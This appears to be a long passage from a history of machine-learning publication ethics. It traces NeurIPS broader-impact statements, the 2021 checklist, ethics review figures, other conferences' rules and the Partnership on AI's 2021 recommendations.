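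The statements also varied in how specific they were. One paper said only, "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts," which gives a reader nothing to check. Another paper presented an algorithm that helps community health workers decide which patients need attention. Its statement said that the algorithm could track far more cases than a person can, which might encourage health programs to switch to "automated calls or texts", and the workers could lose their jobs. A health agency could act on this warning, for example by deciding in advance which visits a person must still make.

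### What consequences authors foresaw

Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the consequences into eleven kinds. A statement could mention several.

| Kind of consequence | Share of 300 statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Shorter training time, or cheaper deliveries by drone |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Genetic risk scores that work best for people of European ancestry |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Safer self-driving cars |
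| Privacy | 19% | Identifying people from their patterns of activity |
| Generalizability | 15% | Extending a method to new problems |
| Accuracy | 13% | Better solutions to practical problems |
| Interpretability | 10% | Models that are easier to debug |
| Environment | 10% | Energy saved or used in training |
| Labor | 6% | Automation of artists' work |
| Media | 6% | Faked images used as misinformation |
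| Wider access | 6% | Training large models on volunteers' computers |

Efficiency, the benefit authors named most often, is an ordinary engineering goal, and many authors did not say how it would help anyone outside the field. The same was often true of robustness and accuracy. Some authors also used "bias" without saying whether they meant unfair treatment of a group of people or a systematic error in an estimate.

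Job losses had been a leading example in the Hecht proposal, but only 19 of the 300 statements discussed labor, and some of those predicted higher productivity instead. About 64 percent identified someone the work might affect, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10 percent gave a time frame for possible effects, usually just "immediate" or "long-term."

One researcher did the coding and discussed the categories with her two co-authors, so other readers might have set some of the category boundaries differently. The percentages are based on mentions, so a passing reference to privacy counts as much as a page on it.

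### Who should prevent the harm

Authors said less about what anyone should do. In 24 percent of the statements, they named or implied someone who should act. They mentioned the engineers who build or use the finished system, companies, policymakers, and sometimes researchers, including themselves. Another 7 percent recommended a precaution without saying who should take it. About two-thirds did neither. The most common advice was about safe use, such as checking that a model's assumptions hold before relying on it. Thirty statements mentioned the environment, but only three recommended reducing the damage to it.

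In 2021, NeurIPS made the statement optional and asked authors to concentrate on harms. Liu and colleagues analyzed 231 statements from that year and found that 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, while only five papers (2 percent) had carried one out. Authors often attributed the danger to other people's use of their work. They pointed to malicious users in 14 percent of statements, and to people applying the method where it was unsuitable in 18 percent.

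Interviews with industry researchers suggest why. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people in the summer of 2023. Of these, 23 worked in industry at the time, and the group had experience at 12 companies. Many believed that their research affected the world only when a product team used it. They wanted to consider its effects but often did not know whether, when or how a team would use it, and had little say in this, so they left the problem to the product teams. They also said that their workplaces rewarded speed and that they lacked tools for assessing research. Microsoft, for instance, required an impact assessment before launching an AI feature, but had designed the assessment for products with a known use.

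Product teams know more than researchers about specific applications, but once a paper is public, anyone can use its method, including people with no product team to check their plans. Two of the study's three authors worked at Microsoft and the third was an intern there, which probably helped them recruit people who would speak frankly. They found participants through personal contacts and company mailing lists, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject.

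### What authors thought of the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. A large majority of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement. Just under half had spent less than one hour, according to Ashurst and colleagues. About 84 percent wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Nearly half said they had not found it challenging.

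Authors were unsure what the statement was for. Almost 90 percent said it was unclear how reviewers would judge it, and more than three-quarters believed reviewers had not considered it at all, although the review form had a question about it. Yet 43 percent felt confident that their own statement met the requirement. Some had not taken it seriously, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others called it a burden on people who were already overworked, or said they were not qualified to write it.

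Some respondents valued the exercise because it made them think about the effects of their work. Respondents overall were split on whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, with 44 percent in favor and 56 percent against, but 92 percent wanted examples of good statements. This fits the finding that some authors had followed the four suggestions in the NeurIPS template almost line by line.

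The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Abuhamad and Rheault worked at Element AI, an AI company in Montreal, and the project began as a discussion among its staff. They posted an open link on social media, mailing lists and chat channels, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and the response rate is unknown. The survey was anonymous and collected no demographic information, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general. No institutional review board assessed the survey. With 37 submitters, each person accounts for almost three percentage points. Authors who had sought help seemed to have fewer papers rejected, but only about six people had sought help.

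The time estimates are more believable than the opinions because they fit the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues measured. Two hours is enough time to write 138 words, but too little to consult an expert in another field, such as sociology.

### Later statements at NeurIPS and elsewhere

Most of the 2020 findings still hold in the venues researchers have studied since. Authors write short statements, mention a few familiar harms, and seldom say what should be done about them. The clearest change is in how many authors write a statement at all, which depends heavily on whether the conference requires one.

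After NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements, Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 33 percent of those accepted in 2021. The median length in the main text was 113 words. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact," so they could have missed discussions that used other words. They checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such discussion, but with a sample that small, a fifth of them could still have had one. Even that many missed discussions would not come close to explaining the fall from about 90 percent the year before. Despite the new instruction to discuss harms, 36 percent of the statements they analyzed also described benefits.

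Language researchers wrote separate ethics sections even less often. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) found 1,580 such sections among 8,048 papers published in 2022 and 2023 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In the 2023 set, the most common content was disclaimers, typically that the work raised no ethical concerns, that the authors had paid their data labelers fairly, or that they followed the ACL's code of ethics. More than a third of the papers with such sections identified no ethical issue. When authors did name one, it was usually bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language or environmental damage. Misinformation came up more often in 2023 than in 2022, possibly because language models had become widely available.

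The same team surveyed 200 people and found that unemployment, impersonation and the replacement of humans came up more often in their answers than in the papers. The respondents were volunteers, mostly aged 20 to 40, but the result still suggests that authors' statements are a poor guide to what worries other people. Prunkl and colleagues had hoped that a collection of such statements would help policymakers.

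Music research shows how much the instructions matter. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, which offered authors an optional extra page for a statement. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. Their statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020, and six reported only that a review board had approved the study. At another music conference, which required a statement, 49 of 50 papers on AI complied. Most of these statements covered little beyond funding, conflicts of interest, consent and sources of data, which was mainly what the conference had asked for.

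Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and two of those discussed copyright infringement. At the 2024 conference, 13 of the 29 statements that discussed possible harms mentioned copyright infringement. The researchers suspected that companies were wary of raising the subject. That is plausible, but the two groups of papers came from different years, and the numbers are small. One of the 25 described a system trained on about 50,000 songs taken from Spotify, and its authors argued in their statement that this was legal.

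The largest recent study covers checklists instead of statements. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analyzed 3,214 of the checklists that EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, published for its accepted 2025 papers. One question asks whether the paper discusses any potential risks. By their count, 53 percent of authors in the main track dismissed it. That figure appears to include many who marked it "not applicable," since they counted only 223 "no" answers. Of those 223, 17 percent left the space for an explanation blank.

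Some authors answered yes but pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical limitations. In 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (16 percent), authors contradicted themselves, for instance by saying they had created no data or software and then that they had documented it. Jinnath and Zhao treated explanations of ten words or fewer as inadequate, which is a rough test because a short answer can be a good one.

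No one appears to have repeated the full 2020 count with recent NeurIPS papers. This would be harder because there is no separate section to extract.

### Stock sentences and language models

ICML gives authors a ready-made statement that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." Authors may copy it word for word if the effects of their work are already well established. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents that create their own software tools, was posted online with ICML's instructions still in place, including the note that authors could use the statement verbatim. One paper doesn't show how common the statement is, and no study appears to have counted it, although a computer could easily search for identical wording. A count would show how many authors used the statement,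 but not how many should have written more, because the statement is true of some papers.

There is also no good estimate of how many authors have a language model write their statement. The EMNLP checklist covers AI assistance in research, coding or writing, but not which parts of the paper the AI produced. ConfReady, a tool its developers presented in 2025, uses a language model to help authors draft their checklist answers. If such tools become common, a statement's length will be an even weaker sign of effort than it was in 2020, when longer statements took more time to type.

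Researchers also use language models to read the statements, which introduces new errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested four models on a statement whose authors expected no significant harm and said their work protected privacy. Three of the four models listed privacy as an ethical concern.

### Whether the research changed

All these studies measure what authors wrote or said, so none can show that a statement led anyone to drop a project, add a safeguard or prevent harm. NeurIPS applied its 2020 rule to every author at once, so there was no control group. It could have required statements from a random half of submissions and compared what the two groups did next. The conference has run experiments on peer review, and in 2021 it had some papers reviewed twice to see whether the decisions agreed.

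Comparisons over time show that the rule changed the papers. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers, which found that authors hardly ever discussed harms or benefits to society. Most authors discussed them at least briefly in 2020, but most did not in 2021, when the statements became optional. Those who kept writing statements may have formed a habit, or they may have cared about these effects already.

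The best evidence on research itself comes from a related practice, in which reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied flagged papers at ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They identified 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found later public versions of 446. They compared each later version with the original submission to see what the authors had done about the concern.

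In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant. In 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. In the other 76, or 17 percent of the total, they had changed their methods or procedures, such as by removing names from data, obtaining consent or restricting access. Some authors had promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the changes out of the next version.

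The study probably misses some of the strongest effects, because an author who abandoned a project over an ethical concern would have no later version to find. It also cannot show that the flags caused the 76 changes, or that every flag deserved a response. But a flag is a specific objection from someone who can influence whether a paper is accepted, so it puts much more pressure on an author to change something than writing a statement in an hour and expecting nobody to read it.

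Nishi and colleagues invited 25 of the authors to talk, and three agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip. Another accepted several criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of data labeling, but still thought the main objection had been to the presentation.

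## 2021: A checklist replaces the statement, and ethics review continues

NeurIPS required a separate statement of broader impact for only one year. In 2021 the new program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, replaced it with a paper checklist of questions that authors answered yes, no or not applicable. They kept the ethics review that NeurIPS had tried out in 2020 and extended it to many more papers.

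### From a statement to a checklist

Before making the change, the chairs read authors' responses to a survey about the 2020 conference, considered the views presented at its workshop on broader impacts, and looked at what other research communities were doing. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The chairs also wanted authors to consider these matters early, so they put the questions into the paper template.

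The NeurIPS chairs expanded the conference's existing reproducibility checklist to cover limitations, research ethics and effects on society. They took ideas, and in some cases exact wording, from other conferences' ethics questions, standard ways of documenting datasets and models, and ACM guidance on reporting negative impacts. Volunteers then tested the questions.

The first group of questions in the 2021 NeurIPS template applied to every paper. Authors had to say whether their main claims matched their results, whether they had described the limitations of their work, and whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts." They also had to say whether they had read the ethics guidelines and made sure the paper conformed to them.

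| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Place for discussing effects on society | A separate section at the end | Anywhere in the paper |
| Effects to discuss | Good and bad | Bad |
| Space | Outside the eight-page limit | Inside a nine-page limit |
| Work with no foreseeable application | Authors could write that the section did not apply | Authors could mark the question "n/a" |
| Authors who discussed nothing | Had to add a statement before NeurIPS would publish the paper | Could answer "no" without being rejected for it |
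| What readers of the final paper saw | The statement | Any discussion in the text, and the checklist if the authors chose to attach it |

Authors could choose to add a short justification for each answer and point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs instructed reviewers to reward, rather than punish, openness about limitations and possible harms.

### A retreat or a broadening?

If the aim was to get researchers to write about downstream consequences, the change was a step backward. In 2020, authors with nothing to say about those consequences had to say so in the paper, where readers could judge it, but in 2021 they could answer "no" on a checklist that readers might never see. The share of accepted papers that discussed effects on society fell from about 90 percent to 33 percent.

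The page limit was probably not the main reason. The median statement in 2020 had 138 words, well under half a page, and the chairs had added a whole page. But they could only encourage authors to use it for societal impact, and many authors would rather describe another experiment.

The loss of the separate section also made ethics review harder. Samy Bengio and Deborah Raji, who chaired that review in 2021, described it with the program chairs in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021). They wrote that the checklist's pointers did not give ethics reviewers enough information to judge whether authors had considered a problem properly. In practice, reviewers had to read whole papers in a short time. The organizers acknowledged that designated sections on harms and limitations make the review easier.

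The checklist covered parts of research that the statement had left out. A theorist who could fairly write "not applicable" in 2020 now had to say whether the paper stated all its assumptions. Authors were also better placed to answer questions about their own data and methods than to predict what strangers might do with their results. The question about societal impact now covered only harms, so it no longer invited authors to advertise benefits, as many had done in 2020. The instruction to reward openness addressed, at least in principle, the problem Jessica Hullman had described, that an honest author might be safer keeping quiet.

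NeurIPS therefore asked authors more about how they had done their research, and authors wrote less about what others might do with it. This was a step back for the purpose Hecht and his co-authors had in mind, though a smaller one than the fall from 90 to 33 percent suggests. Many of the missing statements would have been short and general, and NeurIPS had not been willing to reject a paper for a poor statement in 2020 either.

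### How ethics review works

Ethics review can put more pressure on authors than the statement or the checklist, because it can affect whether NeurIPS accepts a paper. In 2021 it worked like this:

1. A technical reviewer who saw an ethical concern ticked a box on the review form and chose the kind of expertise needed from seven areas, such as privacy, legal compliance or harmful applications. Area chairs could also flag papers.
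2. An algorithm assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers with relevant expertise, while keeping anyone from getting too many papers.
3. The ethics reviewers joined the group discussing the paper. They commented on the problems and suggested changes, and the authors and technical reviewers could reply.
4. The technical reviewers and area chair considered these comments in reaching a decision. The most serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs. Ethics reviewers could not reject a paper themselves.

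Bengio and colleagues recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specified changes, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which the organizers added to the process late, had ten flagged papers and one rejection partly for ethical reasons.

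The 2020 pilot was smaller and stricter. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quoted its program chairs' description of it in *The Ethics Board* (2021). The chairs had an ethics advisor and 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only papers that had also received strong technical reviews. Of the 13 papers that met that test, the chairs rejected four and conditionally accepted seven. Some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the broader impact section, and others needed changes to the research itself, such as removing a problematic dataset.

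The two years' figures are hard to compare because ethics reviewers saw different sets of papers. In 2021 they assessed flagged papers regardless of their chances of acceptance, because the organizers thought all authors could benefit from the comments. NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of the flagged papers, or about 42. It is fairer to compare only the papers that were otherwise publishable. NeurIPS rejected one of about 43 such papers on ethical grounds in 2021, and four of 13 in 2020. Area chairs also screened concerns before passing them on in 2020, so those 13 papers probably had more serious problems on average. Even so, the difference fits the 2021 organizers' description of ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive."

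Fortnow could not tell from the 2020 chairs' account why the four papers had failed. He accepted that there could be legitimate reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data. But he thought such reasons could be hard to distinguish from dislike of a paper's conclusions or research questions. The 2021 chairs promised to publish their criteria before the submission deadline, which let authors know what was expected but did not explain the earlier decisions.

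### What ethics reviewers found

Many of the problems in 2021 concerned how researchers had conducted their studies. Some had used datasets that their creators had already withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others had collected information about people without regard for privacy or consent, or had not described the working conditions of the people who labeled their data. Some studies clearly involved human subjects but had never gone to an institutional review board.

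Some researchers had also found ways to attack AI systems already in public use but had not properly informed the responsible organization before publishing. This was a failure of coordinated disclosure, since there was an organization to notify. Ethics reviewers also wanted more reflection from authors whose systems could produce realistic fake text, faces or voices, or identify people for surveillance.

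Possible harmful applications were the most common reason for a flag, at 52 papers, followed by privacy and security, at 51. The ethics reviewers' expertise did not match the concerns very well. Technical reviewers flagged 34 papers for bias and fairness and 28 for legal questions, but 92 ethics reviewers had expertise in bias and fairness and only 13 in legal questions.

In many cases the ethics reviewers only asked authors to discuss an issue in the paper. In others they recommended further experiments, a different dataset, better documentation, or limits on access to the code or data. Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31 percent. Some said the comments had helped them, and Bengio and colleagues thought some had made significant improvements.

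### How much depended on the reviewers

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers, which showed how consistently reviewers used the ethics flag. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in the first set of reviews and 22 in the second, but only three papers were flagged in both.

If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 of a paper. An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about one time in fifty, so reviewers were responding to something real in the papers. But of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, both flagged only three. When one committee flagged a paper, the other did too about 13 percent of the time. Three papers are too few to give a precise rate, but whether a paper went to ethics review clearly depended a great deal on who reviewed it.

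Reviewers within the same committee rarely agreed either. Across all 9,122 submissions, only eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer.

The ethics reviewers were more consistent. Figures from Bengio and colleagues imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39 percent, neither did in about 35 percent, and they split over the other 26 percent. If they had guessed at the same overall rates, they would have split over about half. They disagreed more often, on about 35 percent of papers, over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. That question is harder because it depends on how much discussion a reader thinks is enough.

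Reviewers mistakenly flagged some papers for ethics review because the results were badly presented. They flagged others for plagiarism, which the form listed by mistake although the program chairs were supposed to handle it. NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions, but the mistaken flags make it hard to know whether being flagged reduced a paper's chances. Reviewers may also have flagged papers that they already disliked.

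Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the program chairs searched all the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to surveillance and face or voice generation, and found papers that no reviewer had flagged. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future organizers run such searches systematically and earlier. These searches can find known datasets and familiar topics, but they are much less useful for new kinds of harm whose terms nobody has thought to search for. Nobody knows how many papers with serious problems went undetected.

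### Ethics review in 2022 and 2023

The next year's chairs set out to make the process more consistent. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported that 128 of the 328 people they invited had agreed to serve. Technical reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track. In 115 cases they did not choose a specific area of concern, and the form gave them no place to explain why they had flagged the paper. The organizers had to examine all 115 by hand to work out what might be wrong, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. They also searched for keywords again to find papers that reviewers had missed.

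Ethical problems were more common in the datasets and benchmarks track. Reviewers flagged 81 papers there, and 31 had confirmed problems. The chairs classed two as minor and 25 as serious. The other four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, though the track's own chairs made the final decision. Datasets probably raise more problems because their creators often have to collect information about real people.

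Many participants were still unsure what ethics review was for. Some asked whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, although NeurIPS had rejected papers on that basis in both previous years. Luccioni and colleagues preferred educating authors to penalizing them. They also decided not to require approval from an institutional review board, because researchers in some countries have much less access to one.

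The NeurIPS ethics review may have had some influence outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started similar internal reviews and had cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. An internal review can begin before a project does, whereas NeurIPS reviews only finished work.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that 502 of 13,321 submissions were flagged in 2023, or 3.8 percent, down from 4.4 percent the year before. The ethics review chairs took this decline as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Their comparison used 474 flagged papers for 2022, while Luccioni and colleagues had reported 500 across the two tracks.

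The chairs' explanation is plausible for the datasets track, where the number of flagged papers fell from 112 to 107 while submissions more than doubled. It is less convincing for the main track, because the form had changed. Reviewers there had to name at least one area of concern in 2023, but in 2022 they had named none for 80 of the 362 papers they flagged, according to the later count. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7 percent in 2022 to 3.2 percent in 2023. A change in the flag rate may also depend more on what reviewers notice than on what authors do. Main-track flags for bias and fairness rose from 47 to 122 in one year, which is too fast for the research to have changed that much.

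### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

NeurIPS issued a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and the finished version in 2023. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) describes the code as a "minimal standard" for all papers. The code is still in force, and NeurIPS (2026) includes it in the main-track handbook for authors and reviewers.

The code's rules on research conduct require authors to pay participants and contract workers at least the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place, respect dataset licenses, and stop using withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticize them. Anyone who creates a dataset about real people should get their consent or explain why that was impossible.

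The rules on downstream consequences mostly cover what authors should consider and disclose. For example, authors should say whether others could use their method for fraud, harassment, hate speech, or impersonating public figures to influence politics. OpenAI had feared several of these uses when it withheld GPT-2. The rules include only two outright prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating research that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

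The code now includes two ideas from the 2019 debate. Researchers who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as limiting access to people who agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security weakness should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

The second rule is easier to apply because the system has an owner who may be able to fix it. The first depends on what counts as high risk, which the code does not define, and a promise of good conduct would not stop someone already planning to break the law. Under another provision, researchers who release their work should make available what outsiders need to examine it, including code and weights. A team with a powerful image generator would have to reconcile this provision with the first rule itself, much as OpenAI and the Grover team did before the code existed.

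NeurIPS can investigate violations even after publication. It can reject a paper, revoke its published status, restrict the authors' participation in future conferences, or inform their employers. These powers are stronger than those the 2020 rules described, but they depend on someone noticing and reporting a violation.

### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

NeurIPS still does not require a section called "broader impacts." Authors should consider possible harms to society and may discuss them anywhere in the paper within the page limit, which is again nine pages. The checklist is compulsory, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. The final version of an accepted paper now includes the checklist, so readers can see the answers. Authors must also disclose their funding and competing interests, as they have had to since 2020.

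By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, and an experiment that year gave authors a language model to check their answers before submission. The model usually offered four to six specific points on each question. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports evidence that this helped some authors improve their papers, though the researchers could not show that the tool caused the changes. Of 52 authors who gave written feedback, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 thought the tool was too strict. Authors thought the tool delivered less than they had expected.

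A "no" on the checklist is still not usually a reason for rejection, but failing to discuss misuse can be. The 2026 handbook gives the example of a paper that does not address its method's dual-use implications. Reviewers may ask for revisions, or they may reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. The scoring guide also lists unaddressed or only partly addressed ethical considerations as possible reasons for the two lowest overall scores. In this respect the current rules are stricter than those of 2020, when NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section. Since reviewers flagged papers so inconsistently in 2021, they will probably use this discretion inconsistently.

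The separate ethics review remains advisory. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) told ethics reviewers that the main program committee alone decides which papers to accept, and that it may in rare cases reject a paper for gross violations of the code. When this has happened, the authors have received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label papers that are under ethics review, and an accepted paper's authors can choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects authors from unfair suspicion but also makes it harder for others to learn what standards the reviewers applied.

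### Rules at other conferences

The other main conferences have kept different parts of the 2020 and 2021 rules. The table compares NeurIPS with the latest instructions from ICML, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for many computational linguistics conferences.

| Venue | Discussion of effects on society | Other compulsory items | Penalty for leaving something out |
|---|---|---|---|
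| NeurIPS 2026 | Expected where relevant, no separate section | Checklist, and funding disclosure after acceptance | Rejection without review if the checklist is missing |
| ICML 2026 | Required statement, stock wording allowed | None on this subject | A general warning that papers breaking its policies will be rejected without review |
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended if the paper raises ethical questions | Statement on the use of AI, and acknowledgment of the code of ethics | None given for omitting an ethics statement |
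| ACL Rolling Review, 2026 | Encouraged | Limitations section and checklist | Rejection without review if the limitations section is missing, and possibly for a faulty checklist |

All four also reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. ACL Rolling Review has the broadest wording, which lets it reject a paper whose authors have "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns," even if they have not otherwise broken its code.

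ICML's requirement is now the closest to NeurIPS's original one. The statement has its own section outside the page limit, and ICML refers authors to a guide written for NeurIPS 2020. ICML encourages authors to think before they use the stock sentence it provides, since ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper. This warning gives authors some reason to be careful only if they think someone is likely to flag their paper.

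In 2022, ICML's *Publication Ethics* made authors follow the NeurIPS guidelines. ICML's *Research Ethics* now adapts those guidelines. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected with their methods, data or applications, but need not fully address speculative uses of a general method. This limit is a practical answer to the complaint that researchers cannot predict everything others will do, but like the exemption at NeurIPS in 2020, it excuses researchers who develop general methods from much of the discussion. ICML is more demanding about copyright, requiring authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address the issue in their impact statement.

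ICLR makes authors read and acknowledge its code of ethics, but lets them decide whether their paper needs an ethics statement, so a paper can leave out how other people might misuse a new model. The organizers planned at first to review the code every year, but the published version still gives August 2020 as the date of its last review. ICLR is stricter about the newer subject of AI use in research. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to have a section disclosing how its authors used AI. ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, modeled its own code, *Ethics* (2026), on ICLR's.

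### Computational linguistics

The NeurIPS checklist has had its clearest influence in computational linguistics. ACL Rolling Review introduced its own version in December 2021 and says in its guidelines that it is largely based on the NeurIPS one. It had previously encouraged authors to use separate lists on ethics and reproducibility but had not required them to submit anything.

ACL Rolling Review now requires authors to say whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. They may answer "no" but must justify it, whereas justifications were optional at NeurIPS in 2021. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to give reasons or point to the relevant sections. Since December 2023 it has also rejected papers without a limitations section, which covers the weaknesses of the method. A discussion of ethics or broader impacts remains optional,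 so authors don't have to write about the harm their method might do if it works well.

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that readers would be able to see authors' answers, in the hope that authors would think more carefully. Jinnath and Zhao still found many weak answers in that conference's checklists, but publication let them and other outsiders check what authors had written.

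Computational linguists also have their own ethics review. In 2021 NAACL's program chairs conditionally accepted seven papers, according to the conference's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). For most of these, they wanted clarification about matters such as human-subjects research and review board approval.

ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* describes the current process. Ethics chairs first check each flag and dismiss the mistaken ones, which avoids some of the wasted work at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. About 4 percent of submissions have gone on to a full ethics review, and each needs only one reviewer. ACL recommends choosing someone from outside the authors' country, because reviewers may come under pressure from their own institutions or governments. Reviewers are supposed to apply the ACL code instead of their own country's laws, so they should not, for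 example, expect every researcher to pay the British minimum wage.

The recommendations combine several older documents and conflict on whether ethics review should cover downstream consequences. The advice for ethics chairs limits them to problems in how researchers carried out the work, while the advice for ethics reviewers also covers dual use and how applications might harm people or society. One of the example reviews for ethics reviewers concerns a hypothetical system that could identify someone as gay or transgender, correctly or not. The reviewer sees no way to prevent the harm with the system in its present form, and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data or code.

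## 2020–2021: The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

On May 6, 2021, after two years of consultation, the Partnership on AI (PAI) published six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. NeurIPS and the other conferences could make rules only for papers submitted to them, while PAI tried to advise the whole field, including the laboratories where research begins. The recommendations were voluntary, and only one laboratory and one journal are known to have cited them when changing their practices.

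### How PAI gathered views

After its dinner with OpenAI in March 2019, the Partnership on AI consulted researchers in small groups and at public events and found that they disagreed about basic matters. Some thought a scientist's only job was to advance science. Others felt responsible for the effects of their work but did not know what to do about them. Many wanted AI to benefit society but disagreed strongly about how to balance openness against possible harm.

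By 2020, the Partnership on AI had concluded that the main obstacles to responsible publication were poor coordination and a lack of resources. In a job notice titled *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, it advertised for a researcher to study both problems through interviews and focus groups.

On May 13 and 20 that year, PAI held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit research group. The institute combined ideas from the meetings with its own analysis in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). It made six proposals:

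- Conferences and journals should use benchmarks or outside experts to help decide what to publish, and keep a record of papers they reject as too risky.
- They should allow extra pages for negative results.
- A network of peers should assess the risks of new models while imagining themselves in different social positions.
- Every venue should require broader impact statements.
- Researchers should publish the results and social effects they expect before they start a project, much as many psychologists now publish their hypotheses in advance.
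- Peer review should become more demanding as the risk increases.

For the last proposal, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested a numerical score. Each risk on a standard list would have a weight for how dangerous it was. Reviewers would score each risk's likelihood from 0 to 5, multiply that score by the risk's weight, and add up the results. Suppose impersonation has a weight of 4 and loss of privacy a weight of 2. A reviewer who scores them 3 and 1 gives the paper 14 points, while a colleague who scores both at 1 gives it 6. If their average of 10 exceeded a set limit, the journal could reject the paper, send it to other experts, or publish it under stricter conditions.

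The score would make reviewers' reasoning easier to compare, but it would still depend on guesses. In the example, one reviewer's doubts about impersonation account for the whole difference. Somebody would also have to choose the weights and the limit.

The institute listed seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms, including a "black market" for rejected research. It thought this unlikely because researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. That argument is weaker in machine learning than in many fields, since researchers usually post their papers online before review. The institute also worried that reviewers might discriminate against researchers from marginalized groups, and proposed an appeals process and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for rejection. Such a list would make reviewers more accountable, but if it named papers rejected as dangerous,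 it could help people find those papers.

### The December 2020 workshop

On December 12, 2020, PAI co-hosted a day-long online workshop at NeurIPS. Rosie Campbell, who led PAI's work on publication, organized it with Carolyn Ashurst of Oxford, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In the call for papers, published by NeurIPS (2020), the organizers asked whether methods of ethical oversight protected vulnerable people and how other high-risk fields had handled the problem.

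The organizers gave most of the day to panels because they thought social media was a poor place to discuss such a nuanced subject. Six panels covered oversight in peer review, harms from AI research, controversial applications, the publication of language research, ways to anticipate risks, and the roles of funders, journals and others. The language panel included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, which had held back GPT-2, and Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce, which had released CTRL in full.

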